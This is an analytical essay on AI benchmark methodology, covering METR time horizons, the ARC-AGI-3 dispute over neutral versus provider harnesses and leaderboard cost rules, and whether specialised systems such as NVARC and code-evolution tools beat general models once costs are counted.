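Price seems to be a minor obstacle for tasks that models can finish. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research estimates that leading models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for roughly 3% of what a human would cost. The speedrun is open-ended, and the agents' difficulty there was finding further improvements.

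METR's results also cover only agents working alone, whereas researchers normally work with AI tools. A person and an agent together might do better than either alone, though METR notes that people with AI help have sometimes done worse than people without it. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR also did not test the newer models Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5.

Better models may eventually make the horizon impossible to calculate, because it exists only if humans overtake the agent at some point. Agents can already beat some human records. In May 2026, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* reported that Opus 4.7 had reached 2,930 steps, beating the human baseline of 2,990 at the time. But Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had together used about 14,000 hours of processor time, which would cost $42,000 at $3 an hour, so the result doesn't show that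 agents were cheaper.

If agents stayed ahead at every budget, METR would drop the horizon and report what each 1% of improvement costs with agents, as it now does for humans. The cost curves would still be useful because a buyer could read that price directly from them.

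## Whether to test the bare model or the maker's own set-up

The organiser of a test also has to choose whether to run every model in the same neutral harness or each in its maker's own set-up. This choice has been most disputed for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games, where OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in a neutral harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's own memory features.

### Intelligence as efficiency

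The case for a neutral harness goes back to *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), a paper by François Chollet, who later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation. Chollet objected to measuring intelligence by skill at a task, because developers can buy skill. With enough built-in knowledge or practice data, they can make a program that plays superb chess and can do nothing else. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires skill at new tasks. In a much simplified form, for a single task:

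intelligence = generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant knowledge a system starts with, and experience is the information it gains from practice. Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the practice covered. The full formula also accounts for how valuable the skill is and averages over many tasks. If two systems learn the same game equally well, the one that started with less relevant knowledge and needed less practice is more intelligent.

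Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because Chollet defines them by the length of the shortest possible programs, which no general method can find. A practical test has to control them instead, as ARC-AGI-3 does by keeping useful priors to a minimum and measuring experience by the number of actions.

A developer who has seen a type of puzzle can write a strategy for it into a system, which may then solve new puzzles of that type without generalising much itself. Chollet therefore distinguishes tasks that are new only to the system from tasks that are also new to its developer. The official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard is an attempt to test systems on the second kind.

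### The case against prepared harnesses

*ARC-AGI-3* describes two kinds of preparation. The first is preparation for particular games. To show how easy this is, the benchmark's designers released a harness that scores 100% on all 25 public games by replaying human players' moves. For this reason, they keep scores on the public games off the official leaderboard. The second is preparation for this type of game in general, for example by training a model on thousands of imitations of the games or giving it a strategy that people worked out.

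At launch, the official leaderboard therefore gave every model the same short prompt and no tools. The designers compare this to a person who walks into the testing centre knowing nothing about the benchmark. The Decoder reports that Chollet argued on X that ordinary people can solve the games without instructions, so a general intelligence should not need hand-crafted help either. He added that anyone who believes such an intelligence is possible should expect it to solve the games eventually. That seems right, but a system can fall well short of general intelligence and still be much more capable than it appears in a particular harness.

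The main evidence against prepared harnesses comes from a test with researchers at Duke University. They built a harness that let a model run Python code to search its record of past moves, and designed it for three public games, LS20, FT09 and VC33. With the harness, the model solved all three in about as many actions as people needed. ARC Prize then tried the harness on the full public set, which the researchers had not been able to see. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of a game called TR87, but the score stayed at 0% on another game, BP35.

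TR87 was not one of the three games the researchers had worked with, although The Decoder described it as a known game and BP35 as an unfamiliar one. The harness therefore helped enormously on one unseen game, TR87, and not at all on another, BP35. ARC Prize concluded that gains on seen games do not carry over to unseen ones, but these results show that the harness's benefits could transfer to new games, though not reliably.

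Later work also suggests that such harnesses help with more than ARC-AGI-3. *PRO-LONG* (2026) describes a light harness that gives ordinary coding agents a complete log of the game, which they can search with code. The log improved results on NetHack, a dungeon game from the 1980s, by up to 2.2 times. It also raised the score on ARC-AGI-3 by 18 points, while extra tools for writing notes added little. With the log, Opus 4.6 scored 42.4% on ARC-AGI-3, compared with an official score of 0.5%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because outside researchers can test only on the public games.

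*Schema* (2026) describes a more elaborate harness, in which the model builds a program that predicts how the game will behave. The harness checks each revision against what has already happened. In one game, a revision made without the check predicted the current level better, but its agreement with the game's history fell from 97.7% to 65.2%. The final program from the full harness reproduced 99.6% of the history. The researchers conclude that leading models can understand unfamiliar environments but need the right harness to do so.

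A defender of the official leaderboard could reply that people, rather than the model, decided to test each theory against all the evidence. Such testing is a large part of learning an unfamiliar game. If a model does it only because its software forces it to, its score overstates how well it would learn on its own.

### Retained reasoning and compaction

OpenAI objects that every test includes some set-up, and that a supposedly neutral one can disable what the product normally does. It made this case in July 2026, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard. The company found the result puzzling because the same model had completed the video game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the problem to two features of the official harness.

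The first concerned the model's private reasoning, the text it writes for itself before it replies. The harness deleted this text after every move. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. With retained reasoning, the text stays in the conversation.

The second feature was that the harness dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Each screen has 4,096 cells, so the conversation could hold at most 42 screens, and Sol lost access to its early discoveries as the game went on. With compaction, the software summarises the earlier conversation when it gets too long, and the model continues from the summary.

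OpenAI ran Sol on the public games with both settings on. Sol scored 38.3%, up from 13.3% in the official harness, and used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. The company did not publish a separate score for each setting.

The scores of 7.8% and 38.3%, which often appear together, come from different sets of games, so the difference between them does not measure the rise. The 7.8% comes from the semi-private set, 55 games that ARC Prize keeps from the public but has to show to model providers during testing. Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2% on the semi-private set, so the 38.3% does not establish that Sol had overtaken it. Opus 5 might also have done better with settings that Anthropic chose.

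There is also no reliable way to convert a score on one set into a score on the other. ARC Prize has described the public games as materially easier than the private ones in one document and as harder than the semi-private ones in another. Sol's two scores in the official harness, 13.3% and 7.8%, fit the first description.

ARC Prize has a reasonable defence of its harness. The launch prompt stated that a model's entire reply would carry over to the next turn, so a model could write its plans there. On this view, deciding what to write down is part of the test. However, the prompt did not mention that private reasoning would be discarded, and OpenAI trains its models in conversations where it is kept, so they probably take poor notes when they have to rely on them.

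This problem is especially serious in a test of improvement within a task. A system can use what it learned from one move on the next only if it still has that information, so a harness that deletes the reasoning prevents much of the improvement the test is meant to measure.

### Which settings are acceptable

Chollet accepted much of OpenAI's argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He allowed general-purpose API settings, which developers can choose when they connect their software to a model, as long as the settings were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and are available to all API users. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable if testers clearly report the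 settings and the cost.

Chollet's rule improves on a ban on harnesses, because the ban depended on where the software ran. ARC Prize gave models no tools but let them use their own behind the API, where outsiders cannot see them. If OpenAI had made compaction an automatic part of its API, compaction could have counted as part of the model. ARC Prize expects the best harness ideas to move behind the API. It gives the example of chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning. This technique began as outside software around GPT-3, and OpenAI later built it into o1.

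The "bare model" on a leaderboard may already include a lot of software. A company that runs its own model can hide this software in the API, while a developer who adds the same software to an open model would appear to be using a harness. Judging the software by what it was made for treats the company and the developer more equally.

The rule is easy to apply to retained reasoning and compaction, which OpenAI uses in ChatGPT and Codex, and to the Duke harness, which researchers built around three of the games. It is harder to apply to PRO-LONG, which contains little that is specific to ARC-AGI-3 and also helps with NetHack, but whose makers had helped to test the benchmark before its release. NVIDIA claims that its agent system AVO, which it describes as general-purpose, raised Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. Checking such a description would require testing the same software on tasks its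 makers had not considered.

### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it both ways. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the model's maker designed. For Astra, these were retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and costs on the semi-private games for six levels of reasoning effort:

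| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

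Astra scored higher and cost less with the Provider Adapter at every effort level. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter beat Astra with maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. ARC Prize also compared the 167 cases, across the public and semi-private sets, in which Astra solved the same game at the same effort level in both harnesses. Even in these cases, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens and ran about 3.66 times as fast, so the saving did not come only from finishing more games.

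Lower reasoning effort generally made the whole run more expensive, probably because a model that reasons less about each move makes more moves, and the harness has to send it the record of the game every time.

Astra's score of 17.5% at low effort is odd, since it scored twice as much with no reasoning effort. This may be because a model with its private reasoning switched off does more of its reasoning in the visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps. That explanation would support OpenAI's diagnosis, but ARC Prize has not tested it, and each figure comes from one run.

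Astra's notes probably also help explain why it did so much better than Sol in the Standard harness. It recorded objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans in its own compact notation. For example, it wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" to record the player's position, what it was carrying and its direction. ARC Prize had seen other models do something similar, but found Astra's notes unusually precise and dense.

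ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, where it could execute code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what it observed. ARC Prize treats this result as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people it tested had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

### What each score can be compared with

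The fair comparison for the 62.7% is with other scores from the Standard harness, such as Sol's 7.8%. Many reports instead compare Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness as well as a different model. The Next Web acknowledges making this mistake in its launch coverage.

The score most comparable to the 99.9% is Sol's 38.3% with the same two settings. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI ran that test itself and used the public games.

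| Model and games | Neutral harness | Retained reasoning and compaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, semi-private | 7.8% | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Astra is far ahead of Sol in both columns, so the choice of harness affects how large the improvement looks but not whether there was one. The choice matters more when ranking different companies' models, because one model may lose more than another without its usual memory features.

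The Provider Adapter seems fairer in one respect for a comparison with people, since human players remember their thinking from the previous move. At maximum effort in that harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize concluded that Astra had surpassed people in action efficiency on these games, but declined to call the model a general intelligence.

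Makers' set-ups create a risk that a company will try many settings and publish the best result. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy call this "benchmaxxing". The Next Web reports that OpenAI's draft announcement gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3 and that the published version gave a higher figure. The draft figure matches the run at maximum effort, and the 99.9% on OpenAI's launch page matches the run at high effort, so the company may simply have switched to its best run. The choice hardly mattered here, because all six Provider Adapter scores were within about three points of one another. ARC Prize published all six, which made this easy to check.

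### The rules of the leaderboards

ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* describes two leaderboards. For one of them, the Verified Leaderboard, ARC Prize runs the tests itself on the semi-private games and requires providers to agree not to retain the data. It reports costs at public retail prices, whatever the provider's own costs are, and uses a single run rather than an average of several.

Each score comes from a single run, so small differences mean little. Astra scored slightly lower in the Provider Adapter at maximum effort than at high effort, but this is more likely to be chance than a sign that thinking harder hurt its performance. One company's one-point lead over another could easily be chance too.

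Commercial APIs on the Verified Leaderboard must bring in more than $10 million a month. ARC Prize reasons that a company with many paying customers needs its model to be good at many things, and so has less incentive to tailor it to one benchmark.

This is a weak safeguard, because a company can please its customers and still train its model on puzzles like those in the test. A ban on prepared harnesses does not prevent such training. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened, perhaps by accident, with ARC-AGI-3's two predecessors. It found that Google's Gemini 3 used the correct ARC colour code in its reasoning, with 3 for green and 6 for magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the code.

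The Community Leaderboard is for everything else, including harnesses built for the benchmark. Entrants report their own scores, and ARC Prize gives each entry only a light review. It may select exceptional open-source entries for verification on the semi-private games. These must finish within 12 hours and cost no more than $10,000 to run, but there is no limit on the computing power used to train the underlying models. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize accepts the semi-private score only if it is within 15 points of the score on the public games.

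### The $10,000 cap

The policy also sets a $10,000 cap for ARC Prize's own tests, which no single semi-private run can exceed. All 12 Astra runs exceeded it, costing between $17,332 and $49,791 each and about $359,000 in total at retail prices.

ARC Prize has not explained this in either the policy or its report on Astra. The cap may be left over from the earlier benchmarks. In December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported a score of 75.7% for a run within the $10,000 limit and, separately, 87.5% for a run that used 172 times as much computing power. But *ARC-AGI-3* already put the cost of testing leading models on the new games at tens of thousands of dollars, which is hard to reconcile with a $10,000 cap.

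Donated credits are another possible explanation. ARC Prize accepts API credits from AI companies and reports retail prices regardless of who pays, so it may have spent less than the listed cost. But there is no public evidence that OpenAI paid for these runs, and the policy has no exception for donated credits.

The rules for which systems the leaderboard displays are also unclear. According to a note on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* in September, it shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, yet ARC Prize's report on Astra refers readers there for the full results.

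The inconsistency could make the comparison unfair. A community developer who wants a verified score must stay within $10,000, while Astra had no such limit in practice, so a cheaper harness might look worse than Astra only because its budget was smaller. Astra's high costs also weaken any claim of efficiency in the ordinary sense. Its best run cost about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

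### Newer results

Other companies have since caught up. In late November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed 100.00% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2. According to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), the GPT-6.2 score came from GPT-6.2 Astra with a provider adapter. That score should therefore be compared with the first Astra's 99.9%, and the difference is too small to show progress.

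ARC Prize promised in September to label the harness for every result, but this list gives a single unlabelled score for each model. It puts GPT-6's 99.95%, evidently from the Provider Adapter, in the same column as Sol's 7.78% from the Standard harness. Anyone who reads down the column will compare the two scores, which The Next Web warned against.

The missing labels make the low scores hard to interpret too. On the same list, xAI's Grok 4.7 scores 10.05% and the October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 5.81%. If those models ran in the Standard harness, some of the gap between them and the leaders may come from the missing memory features. Sol's score nearly tripled when OpenAI switched those features on, so the effect could be large, but Grok and DeepSeek would have to gain far more than Sol did to come close to closing the gap.

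## Whether specialised systems win once costs are counted

A specialised system is often much cheaper to run than a general model, but its makers have usually had to train it and spend their own time developing it first. Two fields have enough published results to check whether the saving is worth it: the ARC puzzles that came before ARC-AGI-3, and program search, in which a computer writes and tests many versions of a program to find a better one.

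### The Tiny Recursive Model

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 consist of puzzles on coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after an unstated change, such as objects dropping as if pulled by gravity. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and every cell of the answer must be right. The rules in ARC-AGI-2 are harder.

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has 7 million weights, while large language models have billions or more. Its designer, A. Jolicoeur-Martineau, reported scores of 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, and ARC Prize gave the work first place in its 2025 paper awards.

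TRM takes in a grid and an identifier for the puzzle. It runs the same small network repeatedly to update a draft of the answer and a set of working numbers. This gives it more computation without more weights. It also produces the whole grid at once, while a language model would write it piece by piece.

The network learns from each puzzle's example pairs during training and never receives them alongside the question. The training data includes the example pairs from the test puzzles, but not the test answers. By the end of training, the identifier stands for the puzzle's rule.

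*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) examines a version of TRM that scores 40% on the 400 public evaluation puzzles. To get that score, the system makes 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle by swapping colours and by rotating, reflecting or shifting the grids, then answers all of them and submits the most common answer. Without this voting, when the network answered each puzzle just once, it scored 29.25%, so more than a quarter of the score came from voting.

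The recursion added less. With voting, the first pass through the network scored 38.25%, and further passes raised this to 40.5%. Recursion may still have helped the network learn during training, but this experiment did not test that.

Roye-Azar and colleagues also replaced each identifier with a blank or random one, and the score fell to zero because the network has no other indication of which rule to apply. Removing the identifier is like asking a person to solve a puzzle without the examples. More importantly, TRM can't answer a new puzzle until someone has trained it on that puzzle's examples, so training is part of the cost of using it.

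### Test-time training and NVARC

Test-time training means training a model on the examples in a test question before answering it. Suppose a puzzle has three example pairs. A system can hide one pair, train a model to predict it from the other two, and repeat this with each pair and with recoloured or rotated copies. It then answers the real question with the adjusted weights and usually discards them before the next puzzle. This is self-improvement within a task, but by changing weights instead of taking notes.

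NVARC, which won ARC Prize's 2025 contest, used this method. According to NVIDIA, its researchers Ivan Sorokin and Jean-Francois Puget built NVARC by fine-tuning a model with 4 billion weights. They trained it on a large collection of artificial puzzles before the contest, and it then trained further on the contest puzzles. ARC Prize reports that it solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.20 per puzzle. The runner-up among the 1,454 other teams scored 16.5%.

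Claude Opus 4.5 was the best commercial model that ARC Prize had tested by December 2025. Adaline Labs' *ARC-AGI In 2026* gives its score as 37.6%, at $2.20 a puzzle. That works out to $5.85 for each puzzle Opus solved, compared with about $0.83 for NVARC. On 100 puzzles, Opus would solve about 14 more than NVARC for an extra $200, or roughly $15 for each additional solution. The specialised system was clearly ahead on cost, though someone who needed the higher score might well pay the difference.

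The advantage was short-lived. Google released Gemini 3 Flash the same month, and it solved about a third of ARC-AGI-2 for roughly the same price per puzzle as NVARC. Gemini 3 Flash could also do many other tasks, while NVARC could only solve ARC puzzles.

### What the price per puzzle leaves out

NVARC's $0.20 covers computer time during the contest. It leaves out the cost of pre-training the team's starting model, generating the artificial puzzles and training on them. It also leaves out the researchers' time, which could easily be the largest cost.

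For illustration, suppose the two researchers each spent 160 hours on NVARC. At the $150 an hour that METR used for the NanoGPT speedrun, their time would cost $48,000. Spread over a test of 120 puzzles, that is $400 per puzzle, or 2,000 times the listed price. NVARC cost $2 less per puzzle than Opus 4.5, so it would have to attempt 24,000 puzzles before the savings covered the researchers' time, even ignoring its lower score. A company with a steady supply of similar problems might reach that number, but few other users would.

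The price of a general model also leaves out some costs, but its maker can spread the cost of development over millions of customers. A contestant who starts from a free open model pays nothing for its pre-training, so the contest price looks lower than it would if the contestant had to pay for everything.

The quoted price of some specialised systems includes their training. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small model that starts untrained. It trains for an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card, using the public puzzles, including the examples in the evaluation set, and then answers the evaluation puzzles. The 67 cents covers the whole run, or about a sixth of a cent for each of the 400 puzzles.

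Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million weights that needs a little over four hours on an H100 to learn and answer. At $3 an hour, this comes to about 3 cents a puzzle. Cognizant's researchers were originally trying to build a program to judge candidate answers. That didn't work well, but the model they needed to produce the candidates became the main result. It is hard to say how much of their time to count in the model's cost.

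AlexNot is the extreme case, since it uses no neural network. Case and Danger explain in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that it searches for the shortest program that reproduces the examples, guided by pattern-matching rules that people wrote. It takes 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per puzzle and is over 5,000 times cheaper to run than NVARC. However, its designers supplied much of the relevant knowledge. In Chollet's terms, AlexNot replaces training with priors, and the running cost does not include the human work that went into them.

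| System | Puzzles | Score | Cost per puzzle | Training in the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC | ARC-AGI-2, private | 24.0% | $0.20 | Test-time training only |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 37.6% | $2.20 | Perhaps a share, through the API price |
| AlexNot | ARC-AGI-2, public | 13.3% | $0.000035 | None needed |
| Vakde's model | ARC-AGI-1, public | 44% | $0.002 | All of it |
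| Cognizant's model | ARC-AGI-1, public | 76% | About $0.03 | All of it |

The cheapest systems do much worse on the harder puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where Vakde's model scores 7% and Cognizant's about 17%. Running eight copies of Cognizant's model together raises its score only to about 22%, so extra spending on the same design seems to improve results very little. On ARC-AGI-1, these systems are good value for anyone who can accept their error rate.

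### Different sets of puzzles

The scores in the table come from different sets of puzzles. This is hard to avoid because ARC Prize keeps a private set for the contest, where programs run without internet access, and tests commercial models on a semi-private set, as it does for ARC-AGI-3. According to *Navigating ARC-AGI*, a guide for contestants, the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 set has 120 puzzles.

Even the people involved can mix up the sets. NVIDIA announced NVARC's 24.03% as a score on the contest's public leaderboard, but ARC Prize lists it as the score on the private set. ARC Prize is probably right, since it ran the contest.

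With only 120 puzzles, luck also affects the scores. A system with a true success rate of 24% will typically score about four points too high or too low. Opus 4.5's lead of nearly 14 points over NVARC is too large to dismiss as luck, but easier puzzles could explain part of it.

Scores on public puzzles deserve more caution, because designers can look at the puzzles while they work. Case and Danger describe AlexNot's 13.33% as level with the top three private scores of 2025. The third-place score was 12.6%, but on puzzles the contestants had never seen.

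### The 2026 contests

The 2026 contest was the last to use ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* set a target of 85% on the private puzzles, within fixed compute limits. Nobody came close in 2025. In 2026, four teams passed the target, according to the winner's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), and to Faisal. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, came first out of 3,543 teams with 91.25%.

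General models had also improved. By late November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, Gemini 4 Carbon at 94.2% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.8%. Fields Model's score is 4.5 points below GPT-6.2's. With about 120 puzzles in each set, a gap this size could easily be due to chance or to differences between the sets.

By the end of 2026, the two kinds of system were close in accuracy, so cost should have decided between them. Fields Model ran offline on the contest's machines with open-source AI, which suggests that it was cheap to operate, but neither the press release nor Faisal gives a cost per puzzle.

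There is better evidence that specialised preparation raised the score. The open model Qwen3.8-27B scored 42.4% on ARC-AGI-2 without contest software. It is a useful reference point because the leading entries in the parallel ARC-AGI-3 contest ran models of about that size. If Fields Model started from a similar model, its software and training roughly doubled the score.

The ARC-AGI-3 contest had a similar result. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, and according to the press release, Fields Model finished 1.4 points behind. In the Standard harness, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2%. The contest entries did about as well as leading commercial models when run without their makers' memory features.

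These contest entries are specialised in a fairly weak sense. According to ARC Prize, the top three entries at mid-year all ran a general open model inside modest software. Tufa Labs' entry let Qwen 3.6 27B write and run Python code. The team found that hand-made tools made the model perform worse, and attributed its gains to better base models and to showing the model images as well as text. The third-placed entry could generate several possible moves and choose between them, but its best run had this feature fully switched off.

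It is therefore unclear how much of the rise from 24% to 91% on ARC-AGI-2 came from better specialised methods. Some of it probably came from better open models, which the contestants got for free. Running NVARC's 2025 software with a 2026 model would show how much. The winning entries are open source, so ARC Prize could also run them on the semi-private puzzles and publish the cost, which would allow a direct comparison with the commercial models.

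### How code evolution works

Program search allows a cleaner comparison, because the specialised system and a simpler one can use the same general model. Any difference in results then comes from the software around the model.

The best-known system of this sort is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025 and which uses a method called code evolution. One problem it has been applied to is fitting 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The search starts with a program that outputs each circle's position and size. A language model proposes edits to the program. An automatic scorer runs the new version, checks that no circles overlap and adds up the radii. The system keeps the best programs and has the model vary them again, often for hundreds of rounds.

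Real systems add a lot to this loop. *CODEEVOLVE* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source system of the same name that keeps several separate populations of programs, which occasionally exchange their best members. When choosing a program to refine, the system favours high scores, so the best program is twice as likely to be chosen as the second best. It also shows the language model other successful programs for inspiration, rewrites its own prompts, and tries more unusual changes when progress stalls.

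A specialised system takes time to build and tune, so we need to know whether it finds better programs than its underlying model would if asked many times.

### The simple-baselines study

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested this with two very simple methods. In the first, random sampling, the model writes many separate programs and the best is kept. In the second, sequential sampling, the model writes a batch of programs, is shown a random selection of those that ran without crashing, and writes another batch. The selection doesn't favour programs with high scores, although favouring them is supposed to be the main advantage of evolution.

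They compared these methods with specialised systems in four fields, each with a different kind of budget:

| Task | Budget | Specialised system | Random sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine mathematical problems | $20 of model calls each | ShinkaEvolve | 2 wins, 2 ties, 5 losses | 4 wins, 2 ties, 3 losses |
| Ten optimisation problems | 50 programs each | ShinkaEvolve | 8 wins | 8 wins |
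| Ten Kaggle competitions | 24 hours each on one GPU | AIDE | 2 wins | 6 wins |
| Designing a harness for AIME | 50 to 90 tested harnesses | ShinkaEvolve and ADAS | Level with ShinkaEvolve | Not tested |

At least one simple method kept up in every field. The study is more credible because Risi works at Sakana AI, the company that built ShinkaEvolve, and Gideoni did part of the work during an internship there. One of ShinkaEvolve's developers helped with the runs.

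The mathematical results are weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Gideoni and colleagues count the problems on which a simple method "matches or exceeds" ShinkaEvolve, which includes ties. Sequential sampling did so on six of the nine problems, but it won outright on only four. Random sampling lost more often than it won. ShinkaEvolve also had only one run per problem, because running all three methods cost over $70 each time. These results show no clear advantage for ShinkaEvolve, but they don't establish that the simple methods are better.

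Some feedback in the loop does seem to help. In the Kaggle competitions, random sampling did much worse than sequential sampling, which differs only in showing the model earlier programs. The evidence is mainly against the elaborate methods for choosing which programs to build on.

### Who defines the search

Gideoni and colleagues improved the result on one problem by reformulating it, without changing the search methods. The goal was to find the lowest possible bound in a certain inequality, and the previous best was 0.3523. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods all lowered it to 0.3521. The researchers then rewrote the problem so that the search was easier and covered a wider class of functions. On the same $20 budget, both simple methods and ShinkaEvolve then reached 0.3482, a further improvement almost 20 times as large as the first.

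People did the rewriting, so it counts as human preparation, as do hints in a prompt. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for the circle problem includes the best known result and advises putting circles in the corners and larger ones near the middle. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with that prompt and in one of three with a plain prompt. If a specialised system gets such hints and its rival does not, the comparison partly measures the difference between their prompts.

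A low cost per discovery can leave out human work. Before a $20 search runs, a mathematician has often spent weeks turning the problem into something a program can search. A fair account would add that work to the cost of both methods, and since it would usually be about the same for each, the relative difference between them would be smaller.

### The loss to a majority vote

In the harness experiment, each search generated harnesses, which are programs that used the small model GPT-4.1 nano to answer questions from the AIME mathematics contest. Each search selected its best harness on the 2024 questions, and Gideoni and colleagues then tested that harness on the 2025 questions.

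All of the chosen harnesses did worse than majority voting, which takes a few lines of code to ask the model each question five or ten times and submit the most common answer. Between the two years, accuracy fell by more than 10 points for the searched harnesses and by about 5 for majority voting. The 2025 questions may have been harder, but this can't explain why the searched harnesses lost twice as much.

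The likely explanation is that the searches picked harnesses that had scored well partly by luck, as with the model in RSIGym that picked its best version on six tasks. Each search compared dozens of harnesses but tested each one only three times on the 2024 questions. When Gideoni and colleagues tested the chosen harnesses ten times each on those questions, they scored lower than they had during the searches.

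As a fairly cheap remedy, the researchers gave every harness a quick test and retested only the top fifth. With this change and a more robust way of comparing scores, random sampling found a harness that did about as well as a majority vote over ten answers. But the majority vote needs no search and costs nothing to design, while Hu and colleagues, who built the rival system ADAS, spent about $300 on one search of this kind.

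### The specialists' reply

Assumpção and colleagues report results that seem to contradict all this. They ran CodeEvolve against ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, another open-source system, with the same model and budget, and CodeEvolve found the best solution on six of the nine problems. They then removed parts of CodeEvolve to see which mattered. No single part explained the results, and they conclude that CodeEvolve performs well because of how its parts work together.

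Both papers could be right. CodeEvolve was compared only with other elaborate systems in that test, so it could beat ShinkaEvolve and still do no better than sequential sampling. Testing a system with parts removed doesn't show that it needs to be complex either, because a system tuned to work with all its parts may do badly without one, even if a simpler design would have done just as well from the start.

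CodeEvolve also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. DeepMind has not released AlphaEvolve, so outsiders can't run the two systems on an equal budget. Nobody outside the company knows how much the published results cost, how many attempts failed or how much help its experts gave, so the comparison doesn't show which system was cheaper.

AlphaEvolve's results also include the best argument for elaborate systems. One problem is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593, while both simple methods reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve reached 402. Perhaps $20 buys too short a search for evolution to help much, since the benefit of building on good programs should grow with longer searches. Or perhaps DeepMind's experts gave AlphaEvolve a much better starting point.

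Gideoni and colleagues expect their findings to hold for larger budgets. They cite a later study by Tsoukalas and colleagues, in which a very simple pipeline was competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding mathematical proofs when experiments cost hundreds of dollars each. This is encouraging for simple methods, but proofs are a different kind of problem, and hundreds of dollars may still be well below what DeepMind spent.

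Another argument for specialised systems is price. With the open model Qwen3-Coder-30B, CodeEvolve beat AlphaEvolve's published results on two circle-packing problems, at about a tenth of the cost of using leading commercial models. Software that lets a cheap model match an expensive one could quickly pay for itself. But sequential sampling might get the same results from the same cheap model, and Assumpção and colleagues did not try it in their main comparison.

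### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive test would give CodeEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods the same model, prompt and problem statements. It should also include a general coding agent such as Claude Code, with the same budget and no special search software. The problems would have to be new, and someone other than the developers should choose them after the developers have stopped changing their systems.

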